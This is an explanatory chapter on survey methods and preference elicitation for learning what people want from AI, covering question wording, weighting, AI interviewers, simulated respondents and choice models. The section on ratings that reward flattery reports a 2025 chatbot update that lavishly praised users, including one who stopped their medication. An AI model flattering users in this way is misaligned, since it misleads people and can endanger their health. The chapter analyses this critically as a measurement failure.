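After the 2008 US election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 35% named the economy when they answered in their own words, but 58% chose it when it was one of five options. Of those who answered in their own words, 43% named an issue that wasn't among the five, compared with only 8% of those who heard the list.

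Survey designers often ask a small group an open question first, then turn the most frequent answers into options for the main survey. If a questionnaire has both open and closed questions, the open ones should come first, because people tend to repeat ideas from earlier questions. People also skip open questions more often. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* covers questions with skip rates from 3% to just over 50%.

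Question wording matters just as much, especially when values conflict. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Similarly, most relatives would presumably like an alert whenever a parent misses a dose, so the team learns more by asking whether they would still want it if the parent objected.

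### Rating, ranking and best-worst choice

Ratings are quicker than a ranking like Rokeach's, but they don't make people choose between values. However, few people can keep a long list in mind well enough to rank it. Pew Research Center recommends offering no more than four or five options in most closed questions.

Best-worst choice makes long lists of values manageable by showing people a few at a time and asking them to pick the most and least important. With four values, these picks settle five of the six possible pairs, because the most important value outranks the other three and the least important also ranks below the two in the middle. The team then repeats the task with different sets of four. A person who thinks all four values are trivial still has to pick one as most important, so it's worth adding a rating or a "none of these matter to me" option.

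Pew Research Center generally avoids lists where people tick everything that applies, because people answer more accurately when they have to respond to each item separately.

### Translation

Back-translation, which Schwartz uses for his questionnaires, catches mistranslated words but is less good at catching correctly translated words that people apply differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes a project in which people from Nigeria, Germany and Japan broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. The Nigerian participants meant that its output should be good, while the German and Japanese participants meant that it should adapt to the student. A survey that asked all three groups to rate "accessibility" would have recorded a consensus. The survey team can find such differences by first asking a few people in each language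 to explain the question in their own words.

### Social desirability, agreement and scale use

People often give survey answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. In *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), Pew Research Center randomly assigned 3,003 Americans to answer the same 60 questions either to an interviewer on the phone or alone on the web. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average. The largest difference was 18 points: 62% told an interviewer they were very satisfied with their family life, but only 44% said so online.

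The pressure can push different people's answers in opposite directions. White respondents were more likely to tell an interviewer that Black Americans face a lot of discrimination (50%) than to say so online (37%), while Black respondents were less likely to tell an interviewer (71%, against 86% online). Some questions that seem just as personal, such as how happy people are, showed no difference, so the team can't correct for the pressure by subtracting a standard amount.

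Parents may be especially careful about how they appear. IPA's *Mode Effects in Remote Surveys* (2021) summarises a study from Kenya in which mothers' reports of their own diets were the same in phone interviews as in other interviews, but scores for their infants' diets were up to 18 points higher by phone. IPA, a research organisation that studies poverty, suggests that the mothers feared disapproval of how they fed their children. Adult children who look after a parent may fear similar disapproval, so they should be able to answer in private, as should residents.

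Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire contains. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981 that about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of a similar group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. If the groups held the same views, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements. Pew Research Center notes that less educated people are more prone to this bias, so it can look like a real difference of opinion between social groups. The remedy is to let people choose between two opposing statements, such as "the robot should tell my family" and "the robot should leave that to me".

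People also use rating scales differently. When Pew Research Center asked people to rate Democratic leaders from 0 to 100, 45% of phone respondents gave a number between 34 and 66, compared with 36% of online respondents. Subtracting each person's average, as Schwartz does, corrects for people who rate everything high, but not for people who stay near the middle, whose scores remain closer together than everyone else's.

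### An AI interviewer and a national survey

Studies with open questions used to have small samples, because somebody had to ask the follow-up questions and read the answers. Anthropic has partly automated this work with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude. Researchers set the goals of a study, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to revise. According to Anthropic, Claude then interviews people in their own language, adapts its follow-up questions to their answers, and helps the researchers find themes in the transcripts.

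Anthropic (2025) first tested the tool in 10- to 15-minute interviews with 1,250 professionals. Almost all of them (97.6%) rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. This is good evidence that people don't mind talking to an AI interviewer, but it doesn't show that they tell it the truth. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as working with them rather than doing the task for them. In Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, people worked with the AI in this way on only 47% of tasks. The two figures come from different people, which may explain part of the gap, but interviewees may also have wanted to sound less dependent on AI than they are.

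In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results. Around the same time, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for a new series, the Anthropic Public Record. Anthropic (2026) published the first results in June.

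| | Interviews with Claude users | Anthropic Public Record |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Users who accepted an invitation | Members of an online panel, weighted to match the US population |
| Question about hopes | "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" | Choose three hopes from a list of 17 |
| Top hopes | Professional excellence 18.8%; personal transformation 13.7%; life management 13.5% | Curing diseases 48%; helping people with disabilities 36%; technological progress and an easier life, 23% each |
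| Question about fears | How AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values | Flag any of 20 harms and rate how worrying each one is |
| Top fears | Unreliability 26.7%; jobs and the economy 22.3%; loss of autonomy 21.9% | Job loss 64%; dependence on AI for thinking 56%; misinformation 52% |

Claude assigned each interviewee's hopes to a single category, but gave their fears as many labels as applied. The follow-up questions influenced which category a person's hopes were assigned to. Many people started by talking about productivity, and mentioned their families only when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. One office worker in Colombia had finished work early and cooked with their mother. An interviewer who stopped one question sooner would have found more interest in professional excellence and less in free time.

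### Weighting

A team can correct a survey for who answered it in the same way as a forum corpus for who wrote it. It gives each person in group *g* a weight, where *W*<sub>g</sub> is again the group's share of the population and *s*<sub>g</sub> is its share of the sample:

$$w_g = \frac{W_g}{s_g}$$

In the Anthropic Public Record, 54% of people who use AI at work every day feared job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all. Suppose a software company asks 1,000 people the same question through its own app. This example uses invented shares of users and omits occasional users to simplify the arithmetic.

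| | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Fear job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work users | 70% | 20% | 0.29 | 54% |
| Non-users | 30% | 80% | 2.67 | 70% |

Without weights, the company would report that 58.8% of people fear job loss (0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 70), but with weights the figure is 66.8% (0.2 × 54 + 0.8 × 70).

Weighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 300 non-users. A standard formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the size of an unweighted sample that would be about as precise:

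$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} \approx \frac{1000^2}{2190} \approx 457$$

The company paid for 1,000 answers, but its results were only as precise as 457 answers would give. Anthropic's survey had a similar loss of precision. A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, but Anthropic gives 0.6, which is what a simple random sample of roughly half as many people would have. One reason is that YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, so the answers from small states have to count for less in the national figures.

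Weights can correct only for characteristics the team measured and included. Anthropic weighted its survey by state, age, gender, education, and race and ethnicity, but not by AI use. If the panel had 10 percentage points too many daily users in place of non-users, the figure for job loss would be 1.6 points too low, which is more than the margin of error. The panel also includes only internet users, but the weights match it to all residents aged 16 and over. Weighting cannot add the opinions of people who are never online, and many users of a medicine reminder may be among them.

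Choosing weights can also mean deciding how much each group's opinions should count. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) leaves out the population weights in a European survey so that the largest countries don't dominate the results. The team building the reminder faces a similar choice. If residents have three relatives each on average, counting everyone equally gives relatives, as a group, three times as much say as residents over who sees the dose log.

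### Sample or question format?

Anthropic's two studies differ by 42 percentage points on job loss, even though the interview category is broader and includes inequality and stagnant wages. Differences between the samples explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. Even among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% feared job loss when they saw it on a list, while 24.6% of North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy. Comparing these two groups removes much of the difference in AI use and geography but leaves a gap of 29 points. Claude users who volunteer for an interview may be unusual in other ways, but the question format is the more obvious explanation.

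The total number of worries supports the same conclusion. At least a quarter of Americans had some concern about each of the 20 harms on the list. Combined with the figures for the top three, this means the average person worried about at least six. Interviewees raised an average of 2.3 concerns. Job loss therefore accounts for at most 11% of the worries in the survey and about 10% of those in the interviews. The list seems to have made people report more worries in general, without making job loss much more prominent among them. The survey also used a low threshold, counting anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

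The choice of sample is more likely to explain why unreliability was interviewees' most common fear. Anthropic found that 79% of the interviewees who discussed this problem had experienced it themselves. People who rarely use AI have had fewer chances to catch it making things up.

The wording alone could explain much of the contrast in hopes. The interviewer asked what AI would do "for you", which encourages people to talk about their own lives, and only 9.4% of interviewees mainly wanted AI to solve problems for society. A list that includes curing cancer encourages people to think about society too. The percentages also have different baselines. If people chose at random, each of the 17 hopes would be in 18% of people's top three, while each of the nine interview categories would get 11%.

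To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to give the open question to a random half of one sample and the list to the other half. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) also recommends checking the interview findings with structured surveys, because the interviews record only what people happen to mention. For now, jobs and the loss of thinking skills belong on a list of public concerns because they rank among the top four fears in both studies, but the percentages are much less useful for deciding which of the two matters more.

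### What 1,500 people asked a chatbot to be

PRISM is a public dataset of people's opinions about AI and their conversations with chatbots. It includes answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers who imagined instructing an AI system and described, in two to five sentences, how it should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale labelled these answers with a codebook adapted from ValueCompass. People asked for truthfulness in 49% of the answers, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter.

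| What people asked for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Helpfulness, friendliness and care | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Keeping people safe from harm | 21% |
| Answers that are easy to understand | 19% |
| Caution, such as admitting uncertainty | 18% |

People meant different things by truthfulness. Most just asked for facts or accuracy. Some wanted the system to present all sides and let them decide, others wanted it to rely on experts and cite its sources, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. A few wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. These wishes can conflict. If someone asks whether a herbal remedy can replace their blood-pressure tablet, a chatbot that follows the experts will say no, while one that gives every view equal weight may leave the matter open. A developer who trained a model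 to be "truthful" based on the 49% would still have to choose between these approaches. Asking people about particular behaviours would help, as OpenAI did in a survey on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act.

On other subjects, people disagreed. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many people also attached conditions, for example that a chatbot should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Raters can't express such conditions when they can only pick the better of two answers.

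The percentages are uncertain because the coders agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, averaged over the categories, was 0.49 between the two human coders, and 0.51 between the main coder and a language model on the full dataset. The human coders disagreed mostly about helpfulness, friendliness and customisation, so the percentages for those categories are probably less reliable than the one for truthfulness. The main coder had seen the model's labels before finishing her own, but the second coder, who labelled a tenth of the answers, had not.

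Only 2% of people asked for privacy, while in the Anthropic Public Record 56% wanted the government to do more than a minimal amount about privacy in AI. The questions are very different, but as with forum posts, people may not mention a value because they take it for granted. The instructions also prompted some answers. Many people who wanted customisation mentioned professional assistance and storytelling, which the instructions had given as examples of situations where an AI system might behave differently.

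Survey results also depend on who answers. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and men were about 12 points less likely to ask for helpfulness and friendliness. These results come from an exploratory analysis that tested many combinations, so they need confirmation. PRISM reportedly covers 75 countries, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also report that it includes only one African country and two in South America. The figure of 75 presumably refers to countries of birth rather than residence.

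### Why satisfied customers are a poor guide

Customer surveys miss the people who gave up on a product. Suppose 200 families try the medicine reminder and 50 return it within a month. If 90% of the families who kept it are satisfied but only 10% of those who returned it are, a survey of current customers will show 90% satisfaction, compared with 70% among all the families who tried it.

Indirect stakeholders, such as the roommate, don't appear in either figure, and their interests can conflict with the customer's. A creative director in Anthropic's test of its interviewer admitted that "my gain is another creative's loss", because AI had replaced a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day. A customer survey of any size would count the director as a satisfied user and leave out the photographer.

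Heavy users are sometimes a good guide to public opinion. In the Anthropic Public Record, the roughly 6% of Americans who use AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm listed in the survey, and trusted AI companies more. But 74% of them wanted the government to be involved in AI, close to the 71% of all Americans who did. A company has to ask other people the same questions to find out where its customers' views are typical.

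### When ratings reward flattery

Customers can also rate something highly because it flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot's absurd praise, and one reported that it had congratulated them on stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. Before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to release it based on the users' response. This was a failure of measurement as much as of training, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't have prevented it.

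Users can tell immediately whether an answer is pleasant, but they often can't tell whether it is right. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 with factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed correct information about Covid-19 vaccines as propaganda. The sample is small, but it shows how people who want truthfulness can reward false answers. Some users do notice the problem, and in Anthropic's interviews, 10.8% complained that AI is too agreeable or encourages delusions.

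A team can test its satisfaction question by including a few friendly answers that contain a known error. If users rate these answers as highly as correct ones, the ratings measure tone, not accuracy. The team can also ask users again a week later, when they may know whether the advice worked, and have a pharmacist rate answers about medicine.

### Simulated respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as respondents. They describe a person to a model, such as a 62-year-old woman from Busan with a high-school education, and ask how that person would answer. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (September 2026), Jang, Min and colleagues tested six current models this way. They gave the models 640 profiles of fictional Koreans and eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two positions to choose from.

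The models' results differed from the real ones by 23 to 31 percentage points. All the citizens simulated by OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of people in the real survey. Based on the shares in Jang and colleagues' table, someone who knew nothing about Korea and guessed 50% for every question would have missed by only 9 points on average, against 31 for GPT-6-sol.

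The models did no better at predicting differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, such as between older and younger people, GPT-6-sol got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. It also made people within a group far too similar. In an environmental survey where people chose their first and second priorities, two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region made identical choices 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two simulated respondents. A team using simulated respondents to look for minority views would therefore miss them.

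Giving GPT-6-sol each person's sex, age, education and region reduced its average error from 41 points to 30, but giving it a full life story left the error at 31. Jang and colleagues ran the models with reasoning mode switched off, so the models might do better with other settings. The researchers also tried the original questionnaires and more varied sampling of answers, but neither closed the gap.

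They also built simulated citizens from the records of 498 real people surveyed before a 2017 public debate on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Before the debate, 57% of the real panel members who took a side wanted construction to resume, while the models' figures ranged from 29% to 89%. After the debate, the real figure was 59%, but all six simulated panels had a majority for stopping. When asked directly, the models correctly named the real panel's decision, so they did not lack information about the outcome.

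Earlier, *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly reported that general-purpose models reproduced survey results unreliably, especially for under-represented groups. Training smaller models on real survey data improved their predictions. But that data has to come from people, and old surveys contain no direct evidence of what residents think of a new product.

Models also answer more like some people than others. Wightman and colleagues had ten models answer questions from the European Social Survey without playing a character, and compared their answers with those of 50,116 real respondents. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and more educated people, and of people from the more Western countries. These groups are often the easiest to reach with an ordinary survey, so a team would most need simulated respondents for other groups, whose answers the models match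 less well.

Jang and colleagues see more promise in using models to collect arguments than to count opinions. A team could ask a model for 20 reasons why a resident might switch off the medicine reminder and add any plausible new ones to the options in its questionnaire. Residents can then mark which ones apply to them.

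## Inferring priorities from choices

Someone can rate both privacy and safety as very important in a survey without indicating how much of one they would give up for the other. Preference elicitation means asking people to choose between, rank or trade off options and inferring their priorities from the answers. The calculations are fairly simple and produce weights that look exact. But people often answer the same question differently on another day, and two people can make the same choice for different reasons.

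### From choices to strengths

In a pairwise comparison, people see two options and pick one. For the medicine reminder, option A might be a robot that reminds the resident again after a missed dose, and option B a robot that alerts the care worker immediately. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option a strength *s* and links the strengths to people's choices:

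$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = s_A - s_B$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, if 70% choose A over B, the difference in strength is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. An even split gives 0, and 90% gives about 2.20. RLHF uses the same model to train its reward model.

The predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 10 to every strength leaves every prediction unchanged. Option A can therefore have a lead of 0.85 even if people dislike both options.

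With three or more options, a team can test the model. If 70% choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, A's strength should be 1.69 higher than C's, and about 84% should choose A over C. If only 55% do, a single scale of strengths doesn't describe these people well. In the worst case, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of strengths can reproduce.

Ten options make 45 pairs, which is a lot to ask about. Ranking is faster, because ranking four options settles all six pairs at once. An analyst can treat the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. But one person's ranking doesn't show whether the top two options were nearly tied or far apart.

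Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a more general model that AI researchers often use:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(c)\big)$$

Here *U*(*c*) is how good the person expects option *c* to be, and *β* is how reliably they pick the better option. When *β* is zero, they choose at random. The choices reveal only the product *βU*(*c*), so a resident with a strong preference who answers carelessly can look the same as one with a mild preference who answers carefully.

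### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose a team puts the choice between the two robots to equal numbers of residents and relatives.

| | Choose A | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 2.20 |
| Relatives | 30% | −0.85 |
| Everyone together | 60% | 0.41 |

Residents strongly prefer another reminder and most relatives prefer the alert, but the pooled result suggests a mild preference for the reminder, which neither group has. The pooled figure also differs from the average of the two groups' preference strengths, which is 0.67. A designer who saw only the 60% might make A the default and expect few complaints, although 70% of relatives had voted against it.

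Teams should therefore fit the model separately for each known group, and for each person who has given enough answers. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) groups participants in a Dutch energy survey by how similarly they rank values, instead of averaging all their rankings into one.

### Options with several attributes

In a conjoint task, each option is a bundle of attributes, and people choose between whole bundles. Two versions of the medicine reminder might differ in how long the robot waits before it alerts the care worker and in whether the resident's daughter can read the dose log. The Bradley-Terry model then gives each attribute *F* a weight *β* instead of giving each option a strength:

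$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

Suppose a resident's answers yield a weight of −0.4 for each hour of delay and −1.0 for the daughter's access. A version that alerts after half an hour and opens the log to the daughter scores −0.2 − 1.0 = −1.2. A version that waits two hours and keeps the log private scores −0.8. The private version scores 0.4 higher, so the model predicts the resident will choose it about 60% of the time. The ratio of the weights is even more useful to a designer, because it shows that the daughter's access bothers this resident as much as two and a half hours of delay.

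The team has to vary the attributes independently. If every private version also waited longer, nobody could tell whether people were responding to the privacy or the delay. The method also can't give a weight to anything the team left out, such as the beeping. The weights show how much each attribute matters to people, but not which values explain why. A resident may dislike delay because she worries about her health, or because she wants her family to stop worrying.

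Much of the evidence on how well this works for moral decisions comes from studies of how to allocate scarce donor kidneys. Researchers ask members of the public which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differ in attributes such as years of life gained, number of children and time on the waiting list.

### Asking the same question again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answer when asked about the same patients again. Online participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and attributes reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The team analysed responses from participants who had answered at least half of the questions.

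They measure stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match the person's most frequent answer, so it can't fall below 50%.

| Repeated pairs | First study (19 people, 4 attributes) | Second study (52 people, 5 attributes) |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to be clear | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Meant to be controversial | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Participants hardly ever changed their answers on clear cases. On the four pairs that really divided them, they departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but its tables don't support the higher figure. Even 14% is a lot for a survey that asks each question once, because someone who departs from their usual answer that often will contradict themselves about 24% of the time when they see the same pair twice.

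Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. In the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). They also had to confirm each choice, and changed fewer than 2% of them. The reversals were most common when the two patients had similar scores under the person's own weights. This is a problem because close calls are also the most informative answers, showing, for example, how many years on the waiting list a person thinks would make up for a child.

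Asking people the same question repeatedly can also show why a vote was close. For one pair of patients, 52.9% of answers favoured one and 47.1% the other. If everyone had answered at random, each person's answers over 20 showings would have matched that person's most frequent answer about 59% of the time on average. The actual figure was 86%, so the near-tie came mostly from people disagreeing with one another.

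Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people about 74%. This gap may understate how much more people resemble their past selves than strangers, because the models of the same person learned from one session each, while those of different people learned from all their sessions. When the team simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, the models for different sessions still agreed only 88% to 89% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could therefore come from training each model on only 60 answers.

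### A change of mind or just noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons behind such reversals in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which appeared at the AAAI conference on AI in 2026. They described patients by eight attributes and analysed the choices of 404 people who had completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and most often when several attributes favoured different patients. More than 1,400 people had started, so these results come from the most persistent participants.

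The team split participants at the median twice, once by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and once by how closely the models of their separate sessions matched.

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important attributes |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more attributes |
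| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many attributes in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many attributes, with weights that seemed to shift |

Someone who uses fewer attributes by the fourth session may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, and that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

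The evidence that the last group changed its weights is weaker than it looks. The team measured the shift by adding up the squared changes in the estimated weights from one session to the next. Squared changes can't cancel out, so error in the estimates would make the sum grow even for a person whose weights never changed, and this group gave the noisiest answers.

Whatever the cause, the instability makes people harder to predict. When the team trained a model on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group in the table than for the first. In three of four tests, the error rate for the last group also rose as the number of questions since training increased.

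A team can partly explain conflicting answers by looking at their order. A resident who picks the immediate alert in three sessions and the private log in the next three has probably changed her mind, while one who alternates is probably undecided. The team can then show the resident both answers and ask which one she stands by, and why.

### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the United States to explain their choices between kidney patients. Many participants' reasoning did not fit the conjoint formula, which assumes that each additional unit of an attribute counts the same, whatever else is true of the patient.

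| What people did | Example | What the formula assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Used a threshold | Having children matters, but one or two makes no difference | The second child adds as much as the first |
| Ignored small differences | Two more years on the waiting list is too little to count | Every year counts |
| Let one attribute depend on another | Children matter only if the patient is young | Children count the same at any age |
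| Put the attributes in order | Children count only if the years of life gained are close | Enough children can outweigh any difference in years |

Half of the participants used thresholds or something similar. For example, one participant treated one child and two children the same because "the suffering is enormous in both situations".

The same attribute could also stand for different values. Some people gave priority to patients who had waited longest because their need was more urgent, some because they had suffered longer, and some because it was fair. A single weight for waiting time would hide these differences, which would matter when a hospital learned that a patient with a short wait had only a year to live.

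During the interview, four people changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One first said that a patient's ability to work was irrelevant, then started using it as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, in some cases because they wanted more information about the patients.

Some evidence supports the simple model, though. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that adding up weights came closest to their own, although none could give exact weights. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, giving the model the patients' actual attributes as well as the differences between them didn't improve its fit. A weighted sum may therefore predict most ordinary choices well enough, but it is likely to fail in unusual cases, such as a patient with six children, and it is a poor guide to people's reasons. The reasons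 people give in interviews also call for some caution, since people may have thought of them only when asked.

### Letting earlier answers pick the next question

A resident won't answer 600 questions about a medicine reminder. Active learning needs fewer because it uses her earlier answers to choose the next question.

Suppose a team wants to know how many hours of delay she would accept to keep the log private, and assumes the limit is between zero and eight. It first asks about four hours. If she accepts, it asks about six, and if she refuses, about two. Each answer halves the range, so three answers narrow it to one hour. Suppose her real limit is three hours, but she misreads the first question and accepts four. The team then asks about six hours and five, she correctly refuses both, and the team concludes that her limit is between four and five. Random questions would have narrowed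 the range more slowly, but they might have included one about three and a half hours, and her refusal would have exposed the mistake.

Real systems handle several attributes at once. One method presents the pair for which its current model's prediction is closest to 50/50. Bayesian methods track many sets of weights that could explain the answers so far, and present a pair for which those sets give confident but conflicting predictions.

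Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared both methods with random questions. They used simulated people so that they would know the right answer and could violate the methods' assumptions one at a time. Each test had 50 simulated people, with up to 50 questions per person.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| The person's weights change partway through | With five attributes, the Bayesian method often recovered and did better than random questions. With ten attributes and a late change, both methods did about as well as random questions or worse. |
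| The person doesn't use a weighted sum | The further the person's real rule was from the model, the smaller the advantage. It mostly disappeared for people who used if-then rules. |
| Answers are noisy, mainly on close calls | The Bayesian method still did better than random questions. |
| The weights vary from one question to the next | Active learning helped only when the variation was small. |

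The simulated weights changed in a single clean switch, but real people's weights probably change less neatly. In the kidney studies, reversals were concentrated in close calls, which the Bayesian method can handle. But people also described thresholds and if-then reasoning in the interviews, and that kind of mismatch removes the method's advantage.

A sensible compromise is to choose some of the questions at random and repeat a few of them. The team should test the fitted weights on the random questions, because active learning mostly picks close calls, which any model predicts badly.

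### Choosing policies and giving reasons

The opinions in the Axies experiments came from participatory value evaluations, in which people choose a set of policies within a limit such as a budget and can explain their choices. They may also see a target, such as a cut in carbon dioxide emissions. A care home could use this method to let residents divide a fixed number of staff hours between immediate alerts, daily visits and night checks.

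*How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes an evaluation of this kind about how a district of Utrecht should replace its heating. Respondents seemed to rely heavily on ideals such as freedom of choice or togetherness, and to care more about these than about cost. Perhaps they do care less about cost, but they were also spending an imaginary budget, which feels different from paying a heating bill.

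The written reasons matter because one choice can fit several values. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used an energy policy survey from the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six options and 876 gave at least one reason. One popular option was to let residents organise their energy supply themselves. Annotators labelled the reasons for this option with the values they expressed. Among the labels for the survey's five most common values, 52% were for self-determination, 22% for cooperation and 14% for cost-effectiveness. A policymaker who took every vote for this option as a vote for self-determination would have misread nearly half of them.

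### From points and reasons to a ranking of values

To estimate a person's priorities from their points alone, Liscio and colleagues first recorded which values are relevant to which options. They counted a value as relevant (1) if annotators had found it in at least 20 of all participants' reasons for that option. A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the options for which it is relevant. Here is their example of one person's points:

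| | Municipality leads | Residents do it | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Major supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points given | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
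| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The method has an obvious flaw. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it comes first, or ties for first, whatever the person chooses.

The written reasons can correct this. Suppose the person explained the 30 points for the market option by writing only about leadership. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation rank higher than leadership, but the person didn't mention them, so the method changes their 1s in that column to 0s, on the assumption that they weren't behind this choice. Cost-effectiveness falls to 70, level with nature, and cooperation falls to 50, below leadership. Liscio and colleagues base this approach on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide. So if a value influenced a choice, it should appear in the explanation.

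That is a strong assumption to make about answers typed into a short text box in an online survey. People leave out values they take for granted, and more than a third of the participants gave no reasons at all.

To test the rankings, two evaluators read people's choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 pairs they both judged (kappa 0.25). On those 122 pairs, rankings based on both choices and reasons matched their judgments 2.64 times as often as rankings based on choices alone. Rankings based on reasons alone did almost as well as the combination, which isn't surprising, since the evaluators read the same reasons. The test shows that an outside reader can learn little about a person's values from their points. Only the participants could confirm whether the rankings are right.

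Liscio and colleagues also propose a system that would rank each person's values twice, once from the points they assigned and once from the reasons they gave. It would then ask the people whose two rankings differ most whether it had interpreted their reasons correctly. If it had, they could reconsider their choice or explain it further. In the medicine example, the system might contact a resident who chose immediate alerts but wrote only about independence.

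So far, the researchers have only simulated this step, using existing annotations in place of people's replies. Picking the people with the largest conflicts worked no better than picking people at random. The system tended to pick people who had written very little. Large conflicts were also too common to distinguish one person from another, since the two rankings were 8 apart on average, on a scale where 20 is a complete reversal. Real replies might be more useful than the annotations were, because participants can explain things that no annotator could have known.

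### Whether preferences can stand for values

Even if a person always made the same choices, those choices might not reveal their values. Smart and colleagues found that 87% of the alignment papers they reviewed use utility maximisation, which rates how good an outcome is with a single number and tries to maximise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this approach leaves out much of what people mean by values.

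A preference is a ranking of options, which can reflect what people tend to choose, what they like more, or what they judge better overall. A resident may like the private log more and still judge that she ought to share it. Values such as honesty, health and helpfulness have much more content than a ranking. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, someone has to work out what another person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to it.

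Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so the preferences alone don't show how someone would judge a new option. Suppose a resident always picks the version that hides the log from her daughter. If she cares about privacy, she will probably also object to a version that shows it to her son, but if she has quarrelled with her daughter, she may not mind.

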